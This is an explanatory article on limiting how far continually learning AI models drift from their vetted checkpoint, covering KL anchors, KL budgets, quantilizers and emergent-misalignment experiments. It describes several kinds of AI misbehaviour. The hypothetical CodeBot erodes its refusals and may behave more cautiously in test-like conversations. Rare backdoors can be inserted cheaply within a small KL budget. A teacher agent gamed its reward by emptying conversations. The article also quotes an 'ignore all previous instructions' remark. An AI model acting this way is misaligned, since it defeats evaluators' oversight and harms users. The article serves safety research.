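# Limiting how far AI models change when they learn after deployment: reference anchors, update limits and rollback

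## Learning after deployment and the model that was tested

Online learning changes an AI model's weights after its release, through repeated small updates that draw on the model's own use. A model that learns from its users can keep up with new facts and stop repeating old mistakes. But the model people use is then no longer quite the one that testers examined before release, and the gap can grow. Engineers can limit this gap in four main ways: tying the model to a tested version, capping its updates, releasing those updates in stages, and going back to an earlier version when something goes wrong.

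### Weights, checkpoints and the usual order

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a model as layers of simple processing nodes with connections between them. Each weight is the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, to improve its performance. Each adjustment is called an update.

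A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at one moment. Two people who load the same checkpoint into the same software have the same model, meaning that it gives each possible response to a prompt the same probability. Their answers still vary between tries because the software draws each one at random from those probabilities. Researchers call this rule for assigning probabilities to responses a policy and write it π_θ(y | x), the probability that a model with weights θ gives response y to prompt x.

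Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before releasing it. Fazl Barez's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The value of the tests depends on the freeze, because it means the model a government institute tests for dangerous capabilities is the one the company releases. The checkpoint that passes these tests is called the vetted checkpoint. To improve a deployed model, companies collect feedback, train a new version, test it and swap it in, and the old test results hold until the swap.

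Praising or scolding a chatbot does not change its weights. When a chatbot seems to remember someone, it is looking up notes in a separate database, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The same article gives two advantages of keeping the weights fixed. If a model updated on every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. The second problem, called catastrophic forgetting, occurs because a neural network stores old and new knowledge in the same weights, so learning something new tends to overwrite what it knew before.

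### How online learning breaks the order

Barez explains the problem through an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, testers ask CodeBot for malware, and it refuses and explains why. They also find that it gives a little help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, with warnings, and that it writes secure code by default. CodeBot passes. Normally, its weights would then stay fixed for months, until its developers had trained and tested a second version. Under online learning, they change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. This produces a long series of slightly different CodeBots, with no clear second version to test.

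Some of those users object when CodeBot refuses. One says they are a security professional and need the code for a penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weak points. Such claims are sometimes true. Another user, out of annoyance, tells CodeBot to ignore all previous instructions. If the updates favour responses that satisfy users, the model learns that people who object to a refusal are usually legitimate. Over thousands of conversations, it becomes less likely to refuse. The malware test results then no longer describe the deployed model, even though nobody attacked CodeBot or decided to make it laxer.

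Over the same six months, CodeBot could also become better at exploiting vulnerabilities just by discussing them with security researchers. It could learn to behave more cautiously in conversations that resemble tests, which would make the results of repeated tests falsely reassuring. Testing continuously is also a problem because the model learns from the tests.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, but there is real research on each half of its story. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method for training models directly on what users write next. The model re-evaluates its earlier reply with the user's next message in context, and training then shifts the weights towards the reply favoured in hindsight. As the paper states, the method does not by itself separate benign signals from adversarial ones, which is roughly CodeBot's problem.

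*SafeAnchor* (2026) measured this erosion by adapting Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, to three subject domains in succession and scoring its safety after each one. With a standard fine-tuning method, the score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then to 61.5, then to 43.6. Each drop was larger than the one before (13.1, 16.8 and 17.9 points), so extrapolating from the first would have underestimated the later losses. The experiment used an old model and three large blocks of training rather than thousands of small updates from users, so the figures are better evidence that safety losses can compound than of how fast CodeBot would lose its refusals.

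In January 2026 Barez thought this kind of learning was still some way off for frontier models, and Gradient Flow complains in *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* that many deployed systems are no better on day 500 than on day one. But the software company Cursor already retrains its coding model on user responses and can ship a new checkpoint every five hours, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Chan points out in the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that many existing techniques for evaluating and aligning models still assume a single static base model.

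### Four levels of adaptation

Much of what looks like learning in today's products doesn't change the model's weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by where the adaptation takes place.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | A model that treats every query separately |
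| In-context | The text of the current conversation | Until the conversation ends | A chatbot that takes earlier turns into account |
| Storage-based | An external store that the system reads and writes | Across conversations, until someone edits the store | A chatbot's memory feature |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or other parameters of the system | Across all later conversations | CodeBot |

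They describe all four kinds of system formally in the same way. At turn t of session s, the system has an internal state z_{s,t}, and it draws its answer to an input x from the distribution p(· | z_{s,t}, x). In a frozen system the state never changes, so the distribution depends on x alone. In the other three the state changes with experience, so the same question can get different answers at different times or from different users' copies.

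Online learning belongs to the parameter-based level, and the four limits are mainly designed for that level. One reason to treat it separately is that harm is more difficult to repair there. An operator can delete harmful text from a store, but Barez notes that nobody knows how to reliably remove harmful patterns from the weights without disturbing everything else the weights encode. A developer may keep one shared model that learns from everyone or let each customer's copy learn separately. Separate copies multiply the work of testing because they drift apart, and Pacchiardi and colleagues regard a full test after every step as infeasible for general-purpose systems.

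### Measuring distance between two models

Drift is the accumulated change in a model's behaviour since its vetted checkpoint. To limit drift one needs a number for it, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. For an updated model π_new, a reference model π_ref and a prompt x, the definition is

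KL(π_new ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_new(y | x) · ln [ π_new(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. In words: take each response, find the logarithm of how much more likely the updated model is to give it than the reference was, and average these logarithms over the responses that the updated model actually gives.

Suppose that, for one borderline request, CodeBot can only refuse or comply. The vetted checkpoint refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. After some weeks of updates the figures are 0.7 and 0.3. Then

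KL = 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ −0.176 + 0.330 = 0.154 nats.

A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise, with no general upper limit. If the vetted checkpoint had given compliance a probability of exactly zero, any nonzero probability from the updated model would have made the divergence infinite. For a whole model, engineers average the divergence over many prompts, so the result depends on which prompts they choose.

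KL divergence differs from an ordinary distance in two ways that matter for online learning. First, it is not symmetric. Swapping the two models in the example gives about 0.116 nats instead of 0.154, so one has to state the direction (updated model relative to reference, unless a text says otherwise). Second, the divergences of small steps do not add up to the total divergence. Suppose CodeBot's refusal rate falls from 0.9 to 0.8, then to 0.7. The two steps, each measured from the model just before it, are about 0.044 and 0.028 nats. They total about 0.073 nats, less than half the 0.154 nats between the first and last models. An engineer who looks only at the latest step, or even adds up all the steps, can badly underestimate how far the model has moved.

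### What counts as a change of goal

KL divergence also doesn't show what changed. Suppose CodeBot learns about a new software library and now recommends it with probability 0.3, where the vetted checkpoint recommended it with probability 0.1. The divergence for that prompt is 0.154 nats, the same as for the weakened refusals. Most people would welcome the new recommendation and worry about the weakened refusals, so telling them apart requires something besides KL divergence.

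In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) defines a model's disposition as its stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests, accepting correction or shutdown, and passing up chances to expand its own access or influence. A goal here means a disposition of this kind, specifically what the model's behaviour aims at, as far as an observer can establish across many situations. The word implies nothing about inner experience. Goal change is a lasting change in that aim across situations. Kaplan notes that asking the model is not a way to detect such a change, because the weights that may have changed also produce the model's description of itself.

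Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in some situations and not in others, so a test in one setting can miss the change. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice and found its answers almost unchanged when it reasoned step by step before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same fine-tuned model gave clearly worse answers.

New knowledge is the easiest change to distinguish from goal change. Pacchiardi and colleagues separate capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do), and both from factual knowledge such as a customer's billing record. A CodeBot that has learned a company's coding conventions has gained knowledge and perhaps skill, but it may still have the same goal of writing code that works. A new propensity is not always a new goal either. In one case they cite, training that rewarded a "nerdy" conversational personality left a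 model more likely to mention goblins, which is a lasting habit but hardly a goal. By contrast, a CodeBot that had come to write whatever code users would accept at a glance, whether or not it worked, would have changed its goal in the sense meant here, even if its skill were the same as before.

Forgetting is harder to separate from learning a new aim. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) observes that the loss of safe behaviour during harmless fine-tuning closely resembles catastrophic forgetting. On that account, a model that stops refusing may have lost a habit rather than acquired a new aim. The remedy would then be to refresh the old training, whereas a model with a new aim might keep pursuing it in situations the refresher training didn't cover. Kaplan adopts Giordani's view that even emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples) is better understood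 as the erosion of earlier alignment than as learning something new. The difference matters to an engineer choosing a limit, though it may not matter much to a user.

### Four limits and what each one bounds

Barez proposes drift bounds as one possible response to the CodeBot problem. These would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state, with automatic re-testing if it moves too far. The essay also suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model has learned, separating the parts of a model that learn from the parts that hold its safety behaviour, and replacing one-off approval with continuous certification. Barez considers none of these fully developed, but engineers already have methods that partly achieve the same goal.

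Anchoring penalises a model during training for departing from a reference model, typically by subtracting from its reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the two. This limits how far the model can move, as long as the reference stays fixed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on AI agents that learn on the job, calls updates unbounded when a model can drift arbitrarily far from its pre-deployment checkpoint, and says that all the risks it discusses are much more severe in that case.

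A rate limit caps how large each update may be or how often updates may happen. This limits how fast the model changes, but small changes can still add up. If CodeBot's refusal rate may fall by at most one percentage point a week, it can still fall from 90% to 38% in a year.

Staged promotion releases an update to a small share of users first, and to more only as it passes further tests. This limits how many people receive a bad update before anyone catches it, but it doesn't limit the size of the update itself.

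Rollback replaces the current model with an earlier checkpoint, which limits how long a bad version stays in use. It works only after somebody has noticed a problem, and it does not remove the cause. A restored CodeBot would face the same users pushing back on the same refusals, and unless the developer changed the learning rule, it would presumably start changing in the same way again.

A rate limit by itself can only slow a change of goal. An anchor to the vetted checkpoint could in principle prevent one, since its bound does not loosen over time, but the bound is in nats, and a harmful change of goal may not need many. Staged release and rollback depend on someone recognising the change, and Pacchiardi and colleagues think the course of a model that keeps learning may be inherently hard to forecast. Much also depends on how goals would change in the first place. *How might continual learning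 affect safety and alignment?* considers three routes most plausible: the incentives of everyday tasks, a model's reflection on its own objectives, and spread from one copy to another.

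## What a KL penalty toward a vetted model guarantees

An anchor reduces a model's reward as its KL divergence from the reference grows. If the reference is always the vetted checkpoint, the penalty applies to the model's total divergence since testing, however many small updates produced it. This limits changes in the model's average behaviour fairly well but limits changes in its rare behaviour poorly.

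### The objective and its solution

Let r(x, y) be the reward for giving response y to prompt x, for example a prediction of how much a user will like it. Training with an anchor looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second is the policy's divergence from the reference, averaged over the same prompts. The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence. At β = 0 the objective is just the average reward, and as β grows the best policy approaches the reference.

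The problem has an exact solution for each prompt. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

To see that this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x). Putting this expression into the objective for one prompt leaves

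J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, shows that under the optimal policy with a KL penalty, the odds between any two outputs are the reference odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). For example, the vetted checkpoint of CodeBot, the imaginary coding assistant, complies with a borderline request with probability 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. If user feedback gives compliance one unit more reward than refusal, the optimal policy complies with probability 0.23 at β = 1, 0.45 at β = 0.5, and 0.9996 at β = 0.1.

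The solution does not distinguish deserved rewards from mistaken ones. If a worse response gets a higher reward, the anchored model still moves towards that response, though less far than it would without the anchor. The solution also treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, and training usually stops before reaching the optimum. The solution therefore describes where the penalty pushes a model, but a trained model may end up somewhere else.

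### Penalty and budget

A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any finite divergence. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten. In the CodeBot example at β = 1, increasing the reward gap from 1 to 10 raises the probability of compliance from 0.23 to 0.9996. A developer who rescales the reward or adds a new source of it can therefore weaken the anchor without changing β.

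Under a KL budget, the developer instead fixes a largest allowed divergence Δ and looks for the policy with the highest average reward within that limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) compares the two forms. The budgeted problem has the same exponential solution, except that a multiplier λ replaces β and is set so that the divergence is exactly Δ. If all rewards grow tenfold, λ grows tenfold too and the best policy stays the same. With a budget of 0.154 nats on the borderline request, CodeBot's probability of complying could not exceed 0.3, however much its users rewarded compliance.

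A penalty implies a budget when rewards have a limited range. Suppose that no two rewards differ by more than R. A policy that scores at least as well as the reference on J must have gained at least β · KL in reward, and it cannot have gained more than R, so its divergence is at most R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is 10 nats, which is very loose. Mroueh points out that most reward models can output any number, and in that case the penalty implies no fixed budget.

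A practical drawback of a budget is that the developer has to enforce it, whereas a penalty goes straight into the training objective. The developer must measure the divergence and, when it exceeds the budget, raise the penalty, shrink the update or reject it.

### Human feedback and over-optimised rewards

Researchers developed the KL penalty for training before release. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) names ChatGPT as the most prominent example of a KL penalty towards a somewhat trusted policy. Its other examples include work by Jaques and colleagues (2017) and Ziegler and colleagues (2019).

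Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, give two reasons for staying near the reference. The reference has abilities, gained in expensive earlier training, that the reward may not measure, and the reward itself is unreliable. They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The ten models' scores for the same response typically had a standard deviation of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 20. In a toy problem with three possible responses, a policy trained on such noisy rewards without accounting for the noise had a 39% chance of ending up worse than its starting point.

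The classic measurement of this problem comes from three OpenAI researchers, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the quantities they needed, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, from which they trained smaller proxy reward models. They then trained language models to please a proxy and tracked the gold score as the divergence from the initial model grew. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve

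R(d) = d · (a − b ln d), with d = √KL,

fitted the gold score well, where a and b depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). Beyond that point, further training on the proxy makes the model worse by the gold standard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve fits methods that learn from comparisons directly, with no separate reward model.

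Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, with or without a KL penalty. The penalty made the model stop moving sooner, much as ending the run early would have done, but did not lead to better responses at a given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, an anchor helps about as much as a well-chosen stopping point, and someone still has to choose the point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical result of a similar form. Under its conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe, while an agent with the right limit on its capability produces valuable outcomes.

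A KL budget that suits one training method may not suit another. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n needs far less divergence for the same improvement. Even at n = 1,000, it uses about 5.9 nats. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised. They also observe that very small, well-targeted changes could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget.

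One of Gao and colleagues' calculations supports online learning. If developers train a new reward model on fresh human feedback at each of k equal stages, the formula predicts a final gold score that is higher by b · d · ln k than with a single reward model. The score is higher because fresh feedback can correct a proxy where the model has begun to exploit it. The calculation assumes that a and b stay constant and that the distances of the stages add up, and they did not test it. It also assumes that the feedback is sound, which is not true for CodeBot when users reward it for giving in.

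### What the divergence bounds

A finite KL divergence guarantees that a response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability. This guarantee has little practical effect because language models normally give every possible string of text some probability, however small.

For everything else, the limit is on how much the model can change. Mroueh uses a standard inequality to show that if a score lies between −M and M for every response, its average cannot rise by more than M · √(2 · KL) from the reference to the updated model. Applying the same argument to the negative of the score shows that the average cannot fall by more than this either. The bound holds for any such score, even a measure of harm that nobody has written down or used in training, and this generality is the most valuable part of the guarantee.

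The inequality limits the change in any event's probability to √(KL/2). At 0.154 nats, no kind of response can become more than 28 percentage points more or less likely. CodeBot's compliance moved by 20 points at that divergence, so the bound is reasonably close there. At 2 nats or more, the bound is at least 100 points, so it rules nothing out. The divergence also limits how much the model can improve. Mroueh shows that a better training algorithm cannot exceed this limit for a given divergence, because the limit depends only on how the reward is distributed among the reference model's responses.

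A bound in percentage points is weak protection against rare disasters. Suppose the vetted CodeBot responds to a certain prompt by inserting a hidden backdoor once in a million times. The cheapest way to raise that probability from p to q is to scale all the backdoor responses up by one common factor and all the others down by another. The divergence is then

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

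For p equal to one in a million, the costs are as follows.

| New probability of the backdoor | Divergence required (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.000014 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00036 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0059 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.082 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.06 |
| 1 in 2 | 6.2 |
| Certain | 13.8 |

Raising the probability of the backdoor response from one in a million to one in a hundred, a ten-thousandfold increase, produces a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. That is roughly half the divergence produced when CodeBot's refusals fall from 90% to 70% on one request. Making the backdoor response certain produces 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million. KL divergence weights each change by how often the updated model gives the response, so a response can become vastly more common and add little to the divergence as long as it remains uncommon.

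Whether training would use the budget this way depends on the reward. By the odds formula, raising the backdoor's probability to one in a hundred takes a reward advantage of about 9.2β over other responses. With β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the advantage is at most 1, so the optimal policy cannot reach that probability. With β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.92 is enough. A strong penalty with a bounded reward can therefore protect against rare events better than a budget that looks small.

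Averaging over prompts hides even more. Suppose the updated CodeBot always inserts the backdoor on one prompt in 10,000 and behaves exactly as the vetted checkpoint did on all others. The KL divergence is 13.8 nats on the affected prompt, but this adds only 0.0014 nats to the average. A limit of 0.1 nats on the average would allow a complete change of this kind on about one prompt in 138. Even at one prompt in 10,000, if CodeBot handled a million requests a day, it would insert about 100 backdoors a day. A developer could instead set a separate limit for each prompt, but only for prompts that somebody has thought to check.

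Banerjee et al. observe that, although KL divergence is standard practice, there is no universal reason to prefer it as the measure of distance. They propose a measure that penalises changes more heavily where the reward is uncertain. In their toy problem, accounting for uncertainty cut the chance of ending up worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. He et al. applied a similar idea to image models and found it enough to penalise the roughly 10% of samples in each batch whose rewards looked least trustworthy. Both methods target errors in the reward, but neither would by itself detect a harmful response that every available reward model scored highly. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also argues that we should expect policies with high proxy reward and low real reward even at moderate divergence.

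### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization, a limit that deals with rare events directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the stated goal, keeps the top-ranked actions that together hold a fraction q of the probability, and chooses among them at random in proportion to their original probabilities. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses from the top 10%. With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it approaches ordinary maximisation.

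The guarantee follows from the way the choice works. Keeping only a fraction q of the base distribution multiplies the probability of each surviving action by at most 1/q. Now take any cost function c that is never negative. Since no action is more than 1/q times as likely as before,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected cost under the base distribution.

A 0.1-quantilizer can therefore do at most ten times the expected harm of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. This bound holds even if the function that measures harm is unknown. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same cap on expected harm achieves more of the stated goal. *Another view of quantilizers* derives the same rule from a different assumption, showing that quantilizing is the most cautious choice for someone who knows only that their measure of success is about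 right on average over the base distribution.

A cap on how much any probability can be multiplied limits rare harms more tightly than the corresponding KL budget. A 0.1-quantilizer multiplies no probability by more than ten, so its KL divergence from the base is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. It would hold the one-in-a-million backdoor to at most one in 100,000. A KL budget of 2.3 nats, with no cap on the ratio, would allow the backdoor's probability to rise to about one in five. The rarer an event is under the reference, the larger the multiple that a given KL budget allows, so no KL budget above zero caps expected harm at a fixed multiple of the reference's harm.

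If rewards are bounded, the optimal policy under a KL penalty makes no response more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model, where R is the range of the rewards. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this cap is about 22,000. β would have to be at least 0.43 to match the 0.1-quantilizer's cap of ten. Best-of-n sampling makes no response more than n times as likely as before.

MIRI notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of base distribution, and that they do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility (average value). Repetition is a serious problem for an agent because the limits multiply across choices. A 0.1-quantilizer can make a single action up to ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so over ten separate choices it can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times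 as likely.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on the kind of error in the goal. It holds when the unstated part of what the designer wants can make an action much worse than it looks but only slightly better. If the error can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading rewards: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. They beat the reward-maximising agents on all three. Compared with plain imitation, they did substantially better on the hopping robot (at q = 0.01) but somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The trained systems only approximated true quantilizers, so the guarantee did not apply to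 them exactly.

The same difficulty would arise with CodeBot. A developer can easily sample from the vetted checkpoint and pick among the best tenth of its responses, but the model doesn't learn from this because its weights don't change. To get the guarantee while updating the weights, the developer would have to keep the probability ratio under the cap for every response to every prompt. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

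### A test against emergent misalignment

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) measured what a KL penalty does in practice, rather than in the worst case, when the training data is bad. They fine-tuned two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, on four sets of subtly harmful examples: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples and trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stayed frozen. The KL penalty, with a strength of 0.1, penalized divergence from the original model on the same examples. The researchers then asked the models 24 open-ended questions unrelated to the training topic, and another language model judged the answers.

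Without a defence, the smaller model gave misaligned answers to these general questions 4% of the time after training on insecure code and 20% to 26% of the time after training on the three kinds of bad advice. With the KL penalty, the rates were 0.4% for insecure code and 1.6% to 2.2% for bad advice. Kaczér and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of about 95%, though their detailed results imply 90% to 92% for the smaller model. For the larger model, the reductions ranged from 86% to 100%.

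The strength of the penalty mattered a great deal. These are the results for the smaller model after training on bad legal advice.

| Strength of KL penalty | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| 0.01 | 23.5% | 22.1% |
| 0.03 | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 0.1 | 3.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 0.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.2% | 0.07% |

The last column shows how well the model learned what the data taught. A penalty strong enough to stop the misalignment from spreading also blocked much of that learning. Few people would mind this when the data teaches bad legal advice, but the penalty works the same way on harmless lessons, and the researchers tested several of those.

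The KL penalty failed most clearly on OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems in which the operators change meaning, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the smaller model to between 30% and 38% correct on the three altered versions. With the penalty it scored 0%, 1% and 0%, the same as before training. The penalty did no damage on the version with normal operators. Kaczér and colleagues designed these artificial problems to expose this weakness. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the model scored zero before training, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how much a KL penalty would hurt real uses.

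Reinforcement learning without a penalty raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With a penalty of 0.1 the model reached 88%, and with 0.3 it reached 78%. With 1.0 it fell to 61%, below its starting score.

Kaczér and colleagues preferred a different defence, which mixes safe examples into the training data. They chose answers to which an aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals. Adding 5% of such data reduced misaligned answers by 94% on average in the smaller model. The model could still learn both OpSwap and the narrow lessons in the training data, which is the main argument for this defence. In the larger model, at the settings they chose, the KL penalty protected better than the added data on three of the four datasets and also produced more coherent answers.

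The study is encouraging for online learning but limited, because it covers one round of training on each dataset, mostly with one run per setting, and never a long series of updates. The percentages also depend on how one measures misalignment. When Kaczér and colleagues repeated part of the judging with a stronger model, the ranking of methods held but the absolute scores shifted. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that such scores can change substantially with the judge or the threshold, even for identical answers, and that they do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the phenomenon itself brittle. A few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, until the researchers evened out the lengths of the responses in the training data. The models could then switch back and forth between good and bad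 behaviour.

The protection also seems to last only while the penalty is applied. Kaczér and colleagues call the KL defence fragile, citing work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread. A developer who relied on an anchor would have to keep applying the penalty in every update.

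## How a model can stay close to its reference and still behave badly

Even if a developer applies an anchor in every update, it can fail if the reference allows bad behaviour. Language models first learn to imitate human writing, and a good imitator gives some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue that reinforcement learning can turn such an action into a model's usual behaviour while adding only a small, one-off amount to the KL divergence from the reference.

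### Why an imitator leaves bad options open

Suppose a developer trains an imitator on records of careful programmers' work, then trains a new model for reward with the imitator as its reference. The developer wants the new model to stay close to the programmers, but the penalty only keeps it close to the imitator. Suppose also that the programmers never delete a customer's files, while the imitator gives deletion a probability of one in a thousand because its records are finite. If the new model matches the imitator exactly, its KL divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the programmers is infinite. Improving the imitator offers little protection, because imitation training reduces the divergence in the opposite direction, from the programmers to the imitator, and that is already only 0.001 nats here.

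The imitator is least certain in new situations, where it has no examples of what the programmers would do and has to spread its probability over many possible behaviours. By Occam's razor, it should give more probability to simpler behaviours. "Say nothing from now on" is simple. So is "do whatever earns the most reward", in the technical sense that a short computer program can specify it, even if the resulting actions are elaborate.

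Reinforcement learning then searches for a high-reward behaviour among those to which the imitator gives some probability. Most of the divergence comes from starting that behaviour. The imitator predicts each action from everything that came before, so once the odd behaviour is under way, the imitator gives a high probability to its continuing, and continuing adds little divergence.

### The theorem, and why more data barely helps

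The four researchers prove this for Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. A program n bits long starts with weight 2^(−n), and programs that predict the data well gain weight.

Theorem 1 applies when an event happens for the first time in an agent's history. For any level of expected reward below the best achievable, there is then a policy that exceeds that level while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator within a bound. This bound is a constant plus a term that grows with the number of bits needed to describe the reward function, the event, and a number that encodes the target reward. It holds for the rest of the agent's life, however long, and does not depend on how safely the trusted people behaved.

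The proof starts from any program that predicts the trusted people and adds code to create a second program, which makes the same predictions until the event happens and predicts reward-seeking afterwards. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the new program starts with 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Past data can't distinguish the two programs, because the event has never happened. When it does, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts reward-seeking. Switching to reward-seeking then adds at most Δ · ln 2 nats to the KL divergence, or about 14 nats if 20 bits of code are enough. A policy could also imitate perfectly until such an event and keep its whole KL budget for afterwards.

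More training data makes first-time events rarer and harder to describe, which raises the penalty for a switch. But the researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Reaching a given time step is itself a new event, and some enormous time step numbers have very short descriptions. The researchers compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite huge datasets.

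### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained an agent on top of the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral. The base version only predicts text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while the base model played the student and also served as the teacher's reference. After each student reply, a separate program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

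The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token but could not find a strength that worked. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered, or it never learned anything. They then built the agent so that its total divergence over a conversation had a fixed budget, which was 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had learned too little.

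With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies, and the student then did the same. The scoring program rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Because empty replies are short, many fitted into one conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the teacher could not silence the student as reliably, but it still used almost its entire budget trying. In both cases, most of the divergence came in the first few replies, as the theory predicts.

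Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. It judged the 10-nat teacher better than the 20-nat teacher 82% of the time, so a larger budget made the behaviour worse.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly fails to reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was more than 10 nats from real teachers, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

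They then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. The average divergence per token halved, from 0.078 to 0.039 nats for the larger budget, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because a longer conversation leaves more room for them after the switch.

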